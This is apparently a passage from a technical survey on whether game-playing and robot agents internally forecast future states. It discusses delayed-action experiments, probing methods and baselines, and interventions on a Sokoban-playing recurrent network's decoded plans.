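predicted state after i + 1 steps = P(predicted state after i steps, waiting action i)

After going through the whole queue, the agent has an estimate of the state in which its next action will take effect, and the policy uses that estimate to choose the action. The results show how much an agent gains from a forecast that model-free training had apparently failed to provide. But P was trained by comparing its predictions with the states that actually followed, so the results aren't evidence that prediction can emerge without such training.

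The gain depended on the opponent. Against the game's built-in fighter, which is mostly predictable, agents with P did slightly worse for the same training time because P made them slower to run and train. When agents trained against each other with a delay of four steps, the one that predicted all four steps beat those that predicted two or none by a wide margin.

They then tested agents against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an agent without P lost all six games after a week of training. An agent with P won three games and lost five after only three days of training. After further training with a delay of 233 milliseconds, it won two and lost five.

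If the original agents had learned an accurate forward model from reward, adding P should have helped much less. The comparison is imperfect because P added parameters and a detailed training target as well as a forecast, and there were few games against the professional. Still, it is good evidence that agents don't always learn to predict well just because they need to. The delay gave these agents a strong reason to learn how the game changes, but ordinary training apparently didn't teach them enough.

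### Human reflexes in recorded play

Behaviour cloning trains on recordings that include human reaction time. When something unexpected appears, the player presses a button a fraction of a second later, after the screen has changed. The recording pairs the press with this later frame and pairs the frames just before it with no action.

*Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) measured the effect by shifting the recorded actions in time before training. With a shift of five frames, for example, the network learned to match each frame with the button the player pressed five frames later. The networks had no memory or record of past actions.

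In one set of Atari recordings, shifting the actions clearly helped in three of the five games. The best shift for those three, *Q\*bert*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Space Invaders*, was five frames (83 milliseconds). In another set, recorded on a version of the games that waited for the player to act, the best shift was only two frames (33 milliseconds) and the gains were smaller, as one would expect if reflexes caused the mismatch. A shift of 114 milliseconds helped slightly in two tasks from the shooter *Doom*. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend pairing actions with frames from about 100 milliseconds earlier.

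A shifted action is a target from the future, but matching it requires very little forecasting. Because the player takes time to react, what was already on the screen largely determined the button press. The network has to learn how the player responds to the current frame and can mostly ignore how the game will change in the next tenth of a second.

People also anticipate, and a cloned agent can copy their timing without learning to anticipate. Suppose a player wants to step back when a car moving at 4 tiles a second is 2 tiles away. If the press comes 0.1 seconds after the decision, the player has to look ahead and decide when the car is still 2.4 tiles away. The recording pairs the press with a frame in which the car is 2 tiles away, so an agent that reacts immediately can match the player's timing by learning to press when it sees the car at that distance.

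Shifting the labels would help with reactions to surprises, but it would make this press too early. Kanervisto and colleagues note that players sometimes plan an action before the event it responds to, so the best shift probably depends on how much of a game consists of surprises. Separating planned presses from reactions would help a study of prediction, since a well-timed press that comes too soon after a surprise for human reflexes can't be a simple reaction.

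### Paused and real-time play

The delay an agent faces also depends on how developers run it. This delay differs greatly between NitroGen and Pixels2Play, the two behaviour-cloned agents compared earlier.

Magne and colleagues evaluated NitroGen with software that controls the game's clock and pauses the game while the network computes, so NitroGen never had to compensate for its computing time. To check that the pauses didn't affect the games, they recorded people's button presses and replayed them with and without random pauses. Both sets of replays visibly diverged from the original after about one minute in games with continuous controls and about three minutes in games with only buttons, so the pauses made no difference to the games' physics.

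NitroGen outputs 16 actions at a time, so it can still act on old information. If it carries out all 16 before receiving another frame, the last action depends on a frame that is 15 steps old, and a car may have moved a long way by then. These later actions are a better place to look for prediction than NitroGen's reaction to the current frame, although a memorised delay could produce the same actions.

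Hidden objects are a more basic problem, because NitroGen keeps no record of how a car was moving before it disappeared. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving the network more than one past frame, even when the frames were further apart, and suggest that a single frame usually contains enough context in these action games. They describe NitroGen as a fast-reacting model that can't plan far ahead.

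The game keeps running while Pixels2Play chooses each action. At 20 actions a second, its history of 200 steps covers 10 seconds, so it could in principle retain a hidden car's speed. On a consumer graphics card, Yue and colleagues found that the smallest version, with 150 million parameters, could process 80 frames a second and the largest, with 1.2 billion, could process 40, which is roughly 12 to 25 milliseconds of computing per frame.

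| | NitroGen | Pixels2Play |
|---|---|---|
| The game while the network computes | Stops | Continues |
| Frames available to the network | 1 | Up to 200 |
| Actions for each new frame | 16 | 1 |
| Main reason its information may be stale | Later actions in each set of 16 | Computing time and the wait for the next frame |

Real-time play requires an agent to allow for delay, but only slightly in this case. A car moving at 4 tiles a second travels 0.1 tiles in 25 milliseconds, or 0.3 tiles including the 50 milliseconds until the next decision. An agent could cope by leaving slightly more room, and most human players face a longer delay. Good real-time play at this speed is therefore not much stronger evidence of prediction than good play in a paused game.

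A researcher could make the test harder by delaying Pixels2Play's frames by 200 or 300 milliseconds. Each frame would still look normal, unlike a black screen. But the network also receives its own past actions, and the frames would show the effects of each action later than in training. An agent with a good forward model might still play badly because of this mismatch. Training one copy with varying delays and another without them, then testing both at new delays, would help show whether poor play comes from unfamiliar timing or an inability to predict.

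## Reading the present and the future from internal activations

Missing or late frames can disrupt an agent's play even if it has a forecast. Probing avoids this problem because researchers record the network's internal activity while the agent plays as usual.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network and runs it on many recorded games. At each step, the researcher saves the activations of one layer and the quantity of interest, such as the position of the nearest car one second later. The probe, a small model, then learns to estimate that quantity from the activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researcher fits the weights on some games and tests the probe on entirely separate ones, because neighbouring frames in a game are so similar that a probe could do well on them by memorising.

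For a quantity such as a position, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe with an R² of 0.9 explains 90% of the variance.

A high R² for future position can be weak evidence of prediction, because a probe can achieve it without any information about speed. Suppose cars can be anywhere along 40 tiles of road and drive at anything from 2 to 6 tiles a second. A probe that can read only a car's present position could estimate its position a second later by adding 4 tiles, the average movement. This estimate would explain 99% of the variance in future position, because positions vary far more than speeds do.

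Predicting the change in position is a fairer test, and the same probe would score 0 on it. But even a perfect score might only mean that the activations encode the car's speed and the probe does the extrapolation. Cars that are about to turn or bounce are more informative. Their future positions are not a weighted sum of their present positions and speeds, so a linear probe can't compute them from those alone.

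### What the activations add to the inputs

A probe for the future should measure how much the activations add to what the agent has already observed. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do this by comparing two probes. One receives a baseline, which here would be the history of observations, and zeros in place of the activations. The other receives the same history and the real activations. For a state k steps ahead, the gain is

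gain(k) = R²(history and activations) − R²(history alone)

Hewitt and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty instead of R², but the comparison is the same.

The gain would be zero with an unlimited probe. The network calculates its activations from the history, so, apart from any random choices, they can't contain information about the game that the history lacks. A powerful enough probe could repeat those calculations from the history itself. The gain is positive only because real probes are limited, so it measures how much information the network has made easier to extract.

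The choice of baseline therefore matters. A linear probe can hardly find a car in raw pixels, so almost any network that recognises cars would beat it by a wide margin, even without predicting where they will go. A stricter baseline uses the cars' exact positions and speeds, taken from the game's memory. If the activations still improve the prediction, the network probably computes something about where the cars will go.

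Suppose the baseline explains 88% of the variance in future position and the probe with activations explains 90%. The activations then account for 2 of the 12 percentage points the baseline left unexplained, or one sixth. If they had raised the score from 10% to 12%, the same 2 points would be only one forty-fifth of the variance the baseline left unexplained.

Some of the remainder may be impossible to predict. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

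(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the cars' random braking limits the explainable variance to 92%, the gap in the example is 4 points, and the activations recover half of it.

The ceiling can also change between tests. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, which required estimating how much the studies really differed. When the networks were tested on a new kind of data, a probe's R² for one of the quantities needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered a similar share of the gap between them, 78% before the change and 82% after it. A probe's score might also fall on a game level with less predictable cars, even if the network's representation were no worse.

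### Probes that learn too much, and agents with habits

A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) by training the same probe on a task with arbitrary answers. In the road game, a researcher could give each of the 40 tiles a random label, A or B, and train the probe to output the label of the tile under the nearest car. The agent had no reason to learn these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them.

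The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe predicts with 90% accuracy whether a car will reach the crossing within a second, and scores 60% on the random labels, its selectivity is 30 points. A larger probe might score 92% and 88%, a selectivity of only 4 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a highly selective probe might still read only the car's present speed, so a study of prediction also needs the input baseline.

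An agent's habits can also let a probe predict the agent's future position even if the agent doesn't represent it. If the agent always walks to the nearest coin, for example, a probe could find the coin, or read which button the agent is about to press, and estimate from that where the figure will be in two seconds.

One remedy is to include the agent's action in the baseline. In *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a robot policy. They use a linear formula to predict the coming change in the scene from the robot's joint readings and upcoming actions, then study only the part of the change that the formula can't predict. In a video game, a researcher could also reload a saved position, force a different button press each time, and train one probe for the result of each button. If the probes can predict every button's result from the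 activations at that one position, the activations contain more than the agent's habitual action.

### The present board in Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result for a game is about the present state of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The network learned to predict the next move from only the names of the squares played, such as A4, without being given the rules or a picture of the board.

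After training on 20 million random legal games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised sequences, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full test set was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across the network's eight layers.

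| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer, nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is an important comparison because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on that network, so the probe can't have computed the board by itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that a linear probe also works on the trained network if it reads whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether the disc is black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher trained it to read the information in the wrong form.

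Li and colleagues also showed that the network uses this information. When they altered the activations so that the probe read one disc as the other colour, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

None of this is yet evidence of a forward model. The moves so far determine the present board, so a network that represents the board is only representing information already in its input. Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next recorded move, much as in behaviour cloning, and because the games were random, looking further ahead would not have improved its predictions. It does need some information about a move's consequences, because a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, but it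 can check this without working out the resulting board. To show a forward model, a probe would have to read that resulting board from the activations for moves that have not yet been played.

### Objectives a minute ahead

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied OpenAI Five in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*. OpenAI Five is a team of five recurrent networks that beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. The researchers trained small nonlinear networks to estimate from OpenAI Five's hidden state how soon certain events would happen, such as the destruction of a tower.

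The target for each decoder was 1 just before the event and slightly less for every step further back. An event 30 seconds away gave a target of about 0.78, and one 90 seconds away about 0.47. Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself, using hidden states from different points in its training. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best after about 10,000 updates, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version tested, at 56,000 updates. They conclude that the agent plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

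However, they compared hidden states only with hidden states from other stages of training. They report no decoder trained on the agent's observations, so we can't tell how much of the forecast could have been made from the visible situation alone. A spectator who sees five characters walking towards a poorly defended tower can also predict that they will attack it. Later versions of the agent may have represented the current situation better or behaved more predictably.

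OpenAI Five was also partly trained to forecast which towers would fall, because it learned a value function, which predicts future reward, and destroying towers earned reward. The discount on future reward corresponds to a horizon of about 14 minutes. We should therefore expect the hidden state to contain some information about which towers will fall.

The decoded events concern both the agent's team and its opponents, but in self-play the opponent was a current or earlier version of the same agent, so predicting it partly meant predicting the agent's own habits. In one match against the champions, the decoder stopped predicting an attack when an enemy came to defend the tower. This shows that the forecast followed the situation, but Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the hidden state to test whether the agent relied on the forecast.

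### Changes in a robot's surroundings

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, did include a baseline from the inputs. They ran OpenVLA, a behaviour-cloned robot policy, on 400 recorded episodes (66,931 steps) from four groups of simulated tasks in LIBERO, a standard test set for robot arms.

Their probes were trained to predict how the embedding of a scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. The embedding is the set of numbers into which OpenVLA first converts an image, averaged over all parts of the image. The target was the future embedding minus the present one, so a probe couldn't score well by copying the present. The table shows the R² of the best probe that used OpenVLA's activations, sometimes together with the present embedding.

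| Task group | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Scores improved as the predictions reached further ahead, up to 30 steps, and fell after about 100. Molinari and colleagues explain that the change over a single step is mostly noise, whereas real movements add up over time.

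The best probes that used activations beat the best probes that used only the present embedding, in every task group and at every horizon. But in an early version of OpenVLA, the embeddings sometimes did better. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model that emerged during training. When they shuffled the labels, the result disappeared for all 123 probes they tested. This rules out chance, but the information could still come from simpler sources.

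One such source is a better description of the present. Averaging an embedding over the whole image makes it harder to tell where things are. Deeper layers may make the position of a cup easier to read, which would improve predictions of its movement even if the network forecasts nothing. The baseline also used only a single frame. That matches OpenVLA's input, but two frames would show which way the arm was moving. Probes given several past steps did no better because they overfitted, so it remains unclear how much a good probe could predict from the history.

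The largest gap is probably the lack of a control for the robot's own actions. In these recordings, much of what changes is the arm and whatever it holds, and the activations lead directly to the next action. A probe can therefore predict much of the later scene by decoding, for example, that the arm is about to move left. No baseline uses the chosen action, so the results don't separate prediction of the robot's movements from prediction of its surroundings.

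The comparison between versions suggests that training plays a role, but not necessarily by teaching the model to forecast. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on the LIBERO tasks narrowed the gap between activations and embeddings, even though it gave the model more practice at acting in these scenes. Molinari and colleagues didn't probe the underlying model before it learned to control robots, which could have shown how much of the information came from pretraining. They also didn't test whether OpenVLA uses the information, because the averaged probes were unsuitable for changing its activations.

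### The agent's own next moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) gave their baseline both the current state and the action just chosen. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently, so thinking ahead helps.

The study compared three kinds of agent. MuZero and a system called Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model. DRC, a recurrent network that processes each frame several times before it acts, has no separate model but gets better with more computation, as if it were planning. IMPALA, the model-free method that Firoiu and colleagues used with delayed actions, was the non-planning agent. For each agent, a separate network learned from up to 50,000 steps of play to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct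 only if all five actions were right.

For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40% with the state and action to 87% with the plan that its search had explored most, a 78% reduction in errors. Thinker's plans helped about as much. This is unsurprising because these agents produce explicit plans and tend to follow them.

The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA also improved predictions of their actions, but only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain plans, or that they may describe the puzzle in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. IMPALA was the example of an agent that doesn't plan, yet its activations still helped, so the second explanation is hard to dismiss.

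IMPALA also shows why the gain depends on the probe. Because IMPALA had no memory and always chose its most probable action, and Sokoban's rules involve no chance, the current image fully determined its next five moves. The predictor given only the image fell short because it couldn't learn to reproduce the agent's calculations and the game's rules from 50,000 examples. When Chung and colleagues instead gave the predictor the results of running DRC and IMPALA inside an accurate learned model of Sokoban, it did better than it had with MuZero's plans.

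A second test was to predict whether, within five steps, the figure would stand on a particular blue square that had no effect on the game. The activations of DRC and IMPALA gave no advantage, probably because the agents had learned to ignore the square's colour. Both tests concern what the agent will do, so they provide little evidence about whether it can forecast anything that moves independently.

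MuZero is designed to use its plans. The study doesn't show whether the information affects DRC's and IMPALA's choices, but later researchers looked for plans inside DRC and altered them, as the next section describes.

### Whether the task will succeed

*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) tested whether robot policies trained only to copy actions contain information about whether an attempt will succeed. It used 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO tasks. The value to predict was 1 at the last step of a successful attempt and 1% less for each step further back, and it was 0 at every step of a failed attempt.

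The researchers trained linear probes on features from several robot policies and from two networks that had never learned to act, DINOv2 and CLIP. DINOv2 learned from images alone, and CLIP learned from images with captions. The table gives the R² for each model's best features.

| Source of features | Trained to act? | New attempts at familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Yes | 0.76 | 0.55 |
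| Pi0.5 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | No | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | No | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | No | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's joint readings | No | 0.20 | 0.11 |

OpenVLA's and DINOv2's features were both clearly informative. OpenVLA's explained about a fifth of the variance that DINOv2's missed on familiar tasks, but only 8% on unfamiliar ones. These figures are rough because the probes received the two sets of features separately. Still, most of the information about success seems to be available to any network that represents the image well. On unfamiliar tasks, OpenVLA's best features even came from its image encoder, before its language model had processed them.

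Some tasks are easier than others, and attempts tend to be closer to success at later steps, so a probe could score well just by identifying the task or the step. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same step. A probe on Pi0.5 picked the more promising frame 94% of the time, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels. However, the two frames can still show different situations. If the robot is holding the plate in one frame and the plate is on the floor in the other, a good description of the present is enough to pick the right frame.

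They then used the probe to help choose Pi0.5's actions. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 sequences of actions. A simulator carried out the first five actions of each, and the probe scored the resulting image. On a plate-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 26.7% to 44.3%, while choosing among the proposals at random gave 33.7%. On a task with a wine rack, the success rate rose from 35.7% to 44.0%. A third task, opening a drawer, showed almost no improvement.

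The simulator supplied the forecast in this experiment, and Pi0.5's features only helped evaluate it. The selection rule also used the simulator's own reward and preferred any sequence that had already completed the task, so the probe may not account for all of the improvement. The decoded outcome depends on both the robot and its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues show that the information is useful to a program that selects actions, but they didn't test whether Pi0.5 uses it when acting alone. The improvement suggests that Pi0.5 doesn't make full use of this information.

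### How training targets change what a probe finds

Researchers could more easily tell where predictive information comes from if they changed only the training target and then probed for the same future. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with robot policies that output actions in chunks of several at a time. The ordinary policy learned only to copy the current chunk. AdaPolicy also produces an internal "evolved state", and a slowly updated copy of the part that outputs actions has to produce the next chunk from that state alone. The error on the next chunk trains the main network, and the copy is not needed after training.

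Yang and colleagues then used linear probes to predict an object's position at several later moments. They removed the stretches in which the object stayed still, since its present position would have been the correct prediction. They also gave the network random noise in place of the recorded actions, so that the actions couldn't reveal the object's later position. The table shows the average error in pixels on a block-stacking task from the RoboTwin benchmark and ten tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark.

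| Training target | Block stacking | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Current chunk | 15.76 | 2.67 |
| One chunk of twice the length | 14.06 | 2.73 |
| Current chunk and features of a future image | 14.07 | 2.55 |
| Current and next chunk (AdaPolicy) | 9.45 | 2.48 |

The next-chunk target made the future much easier to read in block stacking and slightly easier in MetaWorld. It helped more than training on features of a future image. In the ordinary policy, the evolved state was almost identical to the input state, with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Training to copy the current chunk apparently did little to make that policy carry its internal state forward in time.

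Most of AdaPolicy's advantage in block stacking was present in the input to its action-producing part, before the network computed the evolved state. A probe on that input had an error of 10.20 pixels, compared with 16.38 for the ordinary policy. The new target may therefore have worked mainly by improving how the network represents the present, for instance by making it encode which block the robot will need next. Without a baseline of exact positions and speeds, we can't distinguish this from a forecast.

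The objects also move mainly because the robot moves them, so the decoded future reflects both the objects' motion and the robot's behavior. In block stacking, AdaPolicy's error was lower at 48 steps than at 32, perhaps because by then the block has usually arrived where the robot always puts it. A probe could predict that location from the robot's routine.

Yang and colleagues ran one test that depends on the action. They fed candidate chunks into the frozen network and selected the chunks whose evolved state was closest to the state for an image of the goal. The robot came within 2 centimetres of the target in 12.8% of attempts with AdaPolicy and 6.0% with the ordinary policy. Both rates are low, but the difference suggests that AdaPolicy's evolved state reflects some consequences of the proposed actions, as a forward model would.

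AdaPolicy makes no such comparison in normal use. It succeeded more often than the ordinary policy on MetaWorld, at 81.2% against 67.8%, so the extra target helped, but that doesn't show that the policy uses the object positions the probes decoded. AdaPolicy was also trained with a future target, because the next chunk consists of actions that the demonstrator took later.

### A readable future that hardly affects the actions

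Even a network trained to predict images may make little use of its predictions. Wang and colleagues examined Fast-WAM, the robot policy that learns to predict video during training but outputs only actions when it runs. Fast-WAM's activations gave better predictions of how the scene would change than those of an otherwise identical network trained only on actions, especially in the deeper layers.

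They then erased the information about the future from what the action-producing part of the network reads, targeting only the changes that the robot's joint readings and coming actions didn't explain. For comparison, they erased random parts of the same size. Fast-WAM starts each decision from random noise, so its actions vary a little even without any erasure, and they used this variation as the unit of measurement.

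| Layers | Change in actions, future erased | Change in actions, random erasure | Error, future erased | Error, random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.21 |

The error columns show how far the network's actions differ from the recorded ones, relative to the intact network, whose error is set to 1. Erasing the future in layers 18 to 21 increased the error by 11%, while random erasure increased it by 9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the part of the network that produces actions barely uses the information that video prediction put there. It may still use some, because erasing the future increased the error slightly more than random erasure in every row. An average over whole episodes could also hide a few moments when the forecast matters, and tabletop robot tasks have few objects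 that move on their own.

Wang and colleagues next added a small set of layers that pass information from the video part of the network to the actions. In this version, erasing the future changed the actions much more, particularly when done in layers 12 to 20. Success on tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts rose from 51.5% to 72.0%. Adding the same layers without training on future video raised success to only 56.4%.

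## Altering internal plans to see whether behaviour follows

Wang and colleagues measured how much Fast-WAM's actions depended on a forecast by erasing information about the future from its activations. Researchers can learn more by replacing the forecast with a different one. In the road game, a probe might decode from the agent's activations that an approaching car will be past the crossing in one second. A researcher could change those activations until the probe decodes that the car will be on the crossing, without changing the picture on the screen. An agent that uses the forecast should then keep the figure on the kerb.

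Decoding can't show that an agent acts on its internal plan, because a network can carry information that doesn't affect its actions. In an intervention, the researcher chooses which future the network represents and keeps the present fixed, so a correlation between the present and the future can't explain a change in the agent's action.

Almost any large change to a network's activations will alter its behaviour, usually for the worse. An intervention is therefore good evidence only if the agent does what the altered forecast implies, and does so more often than after a random change of the same size. The most thorough tests of this kind on a model-free agent used a puzzle game.

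### Sokoban and the DRC network

Chung and colleagues used the box-pushing game Sokoban. Standard levels have four boxes and four targets among walls on an 8 × 8 grid. The player pushes a box one square by stepping into it, if nothing is in the way, and can't pull it back.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced DRC to test whether a network made of standard parts could learn to plan without a model of the game. The network's memory is a grid that matches the board, with a list of numbers for each square. To update a square, the network combines its numbers with those of the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The main version has three layers of this memory and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each move.

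Guez and colleagues trained DRC only on reward. It gained points for finishing a level and for putting boxes on targets, and lost a small amount for every step. The network also learned a value function, so it was trained to predict future reward, but not where the boxes would be later. After a billion steps, DRC solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An earlier agent that simulates the game with a learned model solved 84% in the same set-up.

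Guez and colleagues then tested whether extra processing time improved DRC's play. At the start of a level, they made the figure stand still for up to 10 steps while the network kept processing the same picture. This raised DRC's success on harder levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, did not improve. Planning would explain DRC's gain, but so would a slow process of recognising familiar patterns. They defined planning by behaviour, so they did not try to separate the two.

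### Decoding a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent that they had trained for 250 million steps. They expected the network to store a plan in pieces, one for each square of the board, and they trained probes to read two things about every square:

- the direction from which the figure will next step onto it
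- the direction in which the figure will next push a box off it

Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers depend on all the agent's later moves, so nobody can know them until the level is over.

The probes were linear and very small. To read a square, a probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, so it had 160 weights, 32 for each of its five possible answers. It did far better than a probe that received the picture of the square instead, but that baseline is easy to beat because one square of the picture contains almost nothing about the route a box will take. Adding the numbers stored for the eight surrounding squares hardly improved the probe, so the network apparently keeps its information about each square at the matching position in its memory.

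The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over several ticks, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and often several grew at once. In some levels, the decoded plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. In others, it first sent a box down a corridor, then switched to a longer route because the figure could not have got behind the box to push it. Bush and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often each kind of revision happens.

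They also built levels to measure how far ahead the agent looks. Each level has a target at the mouth of a corridor, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. With a corridor 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To do as well, it needed to stand still for two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. We would expect this if a route spreads back from the far end by a few squares per tick, and the decoded plans showed this happening.

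### Sending the agent the long way round

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the figure could take a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent chose the short way. To change its plan, they added the probe's own weights to the memory:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for one square, and w is the list of weights the probe uses to detect a particular answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" at squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these interventions with adding random vectors of similar size.

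| Layer altered | Figure takes long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked, probably because disturbing the memory along the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success varied greatly between vectors, whereas the probes' weights worked consistently. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they marked only the start of the long route and the network filled in the rest, so the decoded plan also changed beyond the squares they had altered.

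These levels were simple and made for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on the hardest standard levels, where they tried to change single moves. They used the smallest change to the activations h that raises a probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The vector p holds the probe's weights, and h·p is the probe's output. If the output is 5 and α is 30, the formula adds just enough of p to raise the output by 25. If the output is already above 30, the activations stay as they are.

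The table shows how well each probe predicted the future and how often changing its output changed the agent's action to match. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100, and both missed and false predictions lower it.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Action changed, average | Action changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the figure | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
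| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average for boxes is low partly because the agent often still avoided pushes that would leave a box stuck. The best case allows for this by counting an intervention as successful if it could produce at least one of the three alternative moves without leaving the box stuck.

The probes for the figure's direction and for the next box predicted the future fairly well, but changing what they read had little effect on the agent. Decoding is therefore not enough, since on its own it would have suggested that the agent used all four kinds of information. Even the box plan could change. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed that.

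### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They measured how well probes could decode each copy's plans, and how many more levels it solved when it had to stand still for five steps first. The two rose together, so the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the time its plans became readable. General improvement during training could raise both, but one would expect this match if the agent spends the extra time on its plan.

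The trained agent also takes extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the figure sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. The plans they decoded at the start of these circles were worse than usual for that point in a level, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68, but then improved faster than usual. When the researchers made the figure stand still for six steps at the start of a level, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with a pause of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle, for at least 30 steps.

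These results fit an agent that waits until its plan is ready. A reactive policy would gain nothing from waiting, because delays are penalised and nothing in the game changes in the meantime.

### How routes grow and stop

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Each of DRC's three layers stores 32 numbers per square, so the network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. By inspecting the channels one at a time, they found 59 that store routes. One of these, for example, has high values at the squares from which a box will go right. When they stopped the 59 channels from carrying over information from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 route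 channels chosen at random.

The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to the picture switch on route channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each route by a square at a time. If a channel marks a push to the right, they pass the mark to the next square on the right, where the box would be after that push. Similar weights work backwards from the targets, and weaker ones allow a route to turn.
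3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a route from growing into them. The extending weights also carry these negative values back along a blocked route and cancel its last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where two routes need the same box to go in different directions, each direction's channel suppresses the others, and the strongest one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other. Both routes then stayed active.

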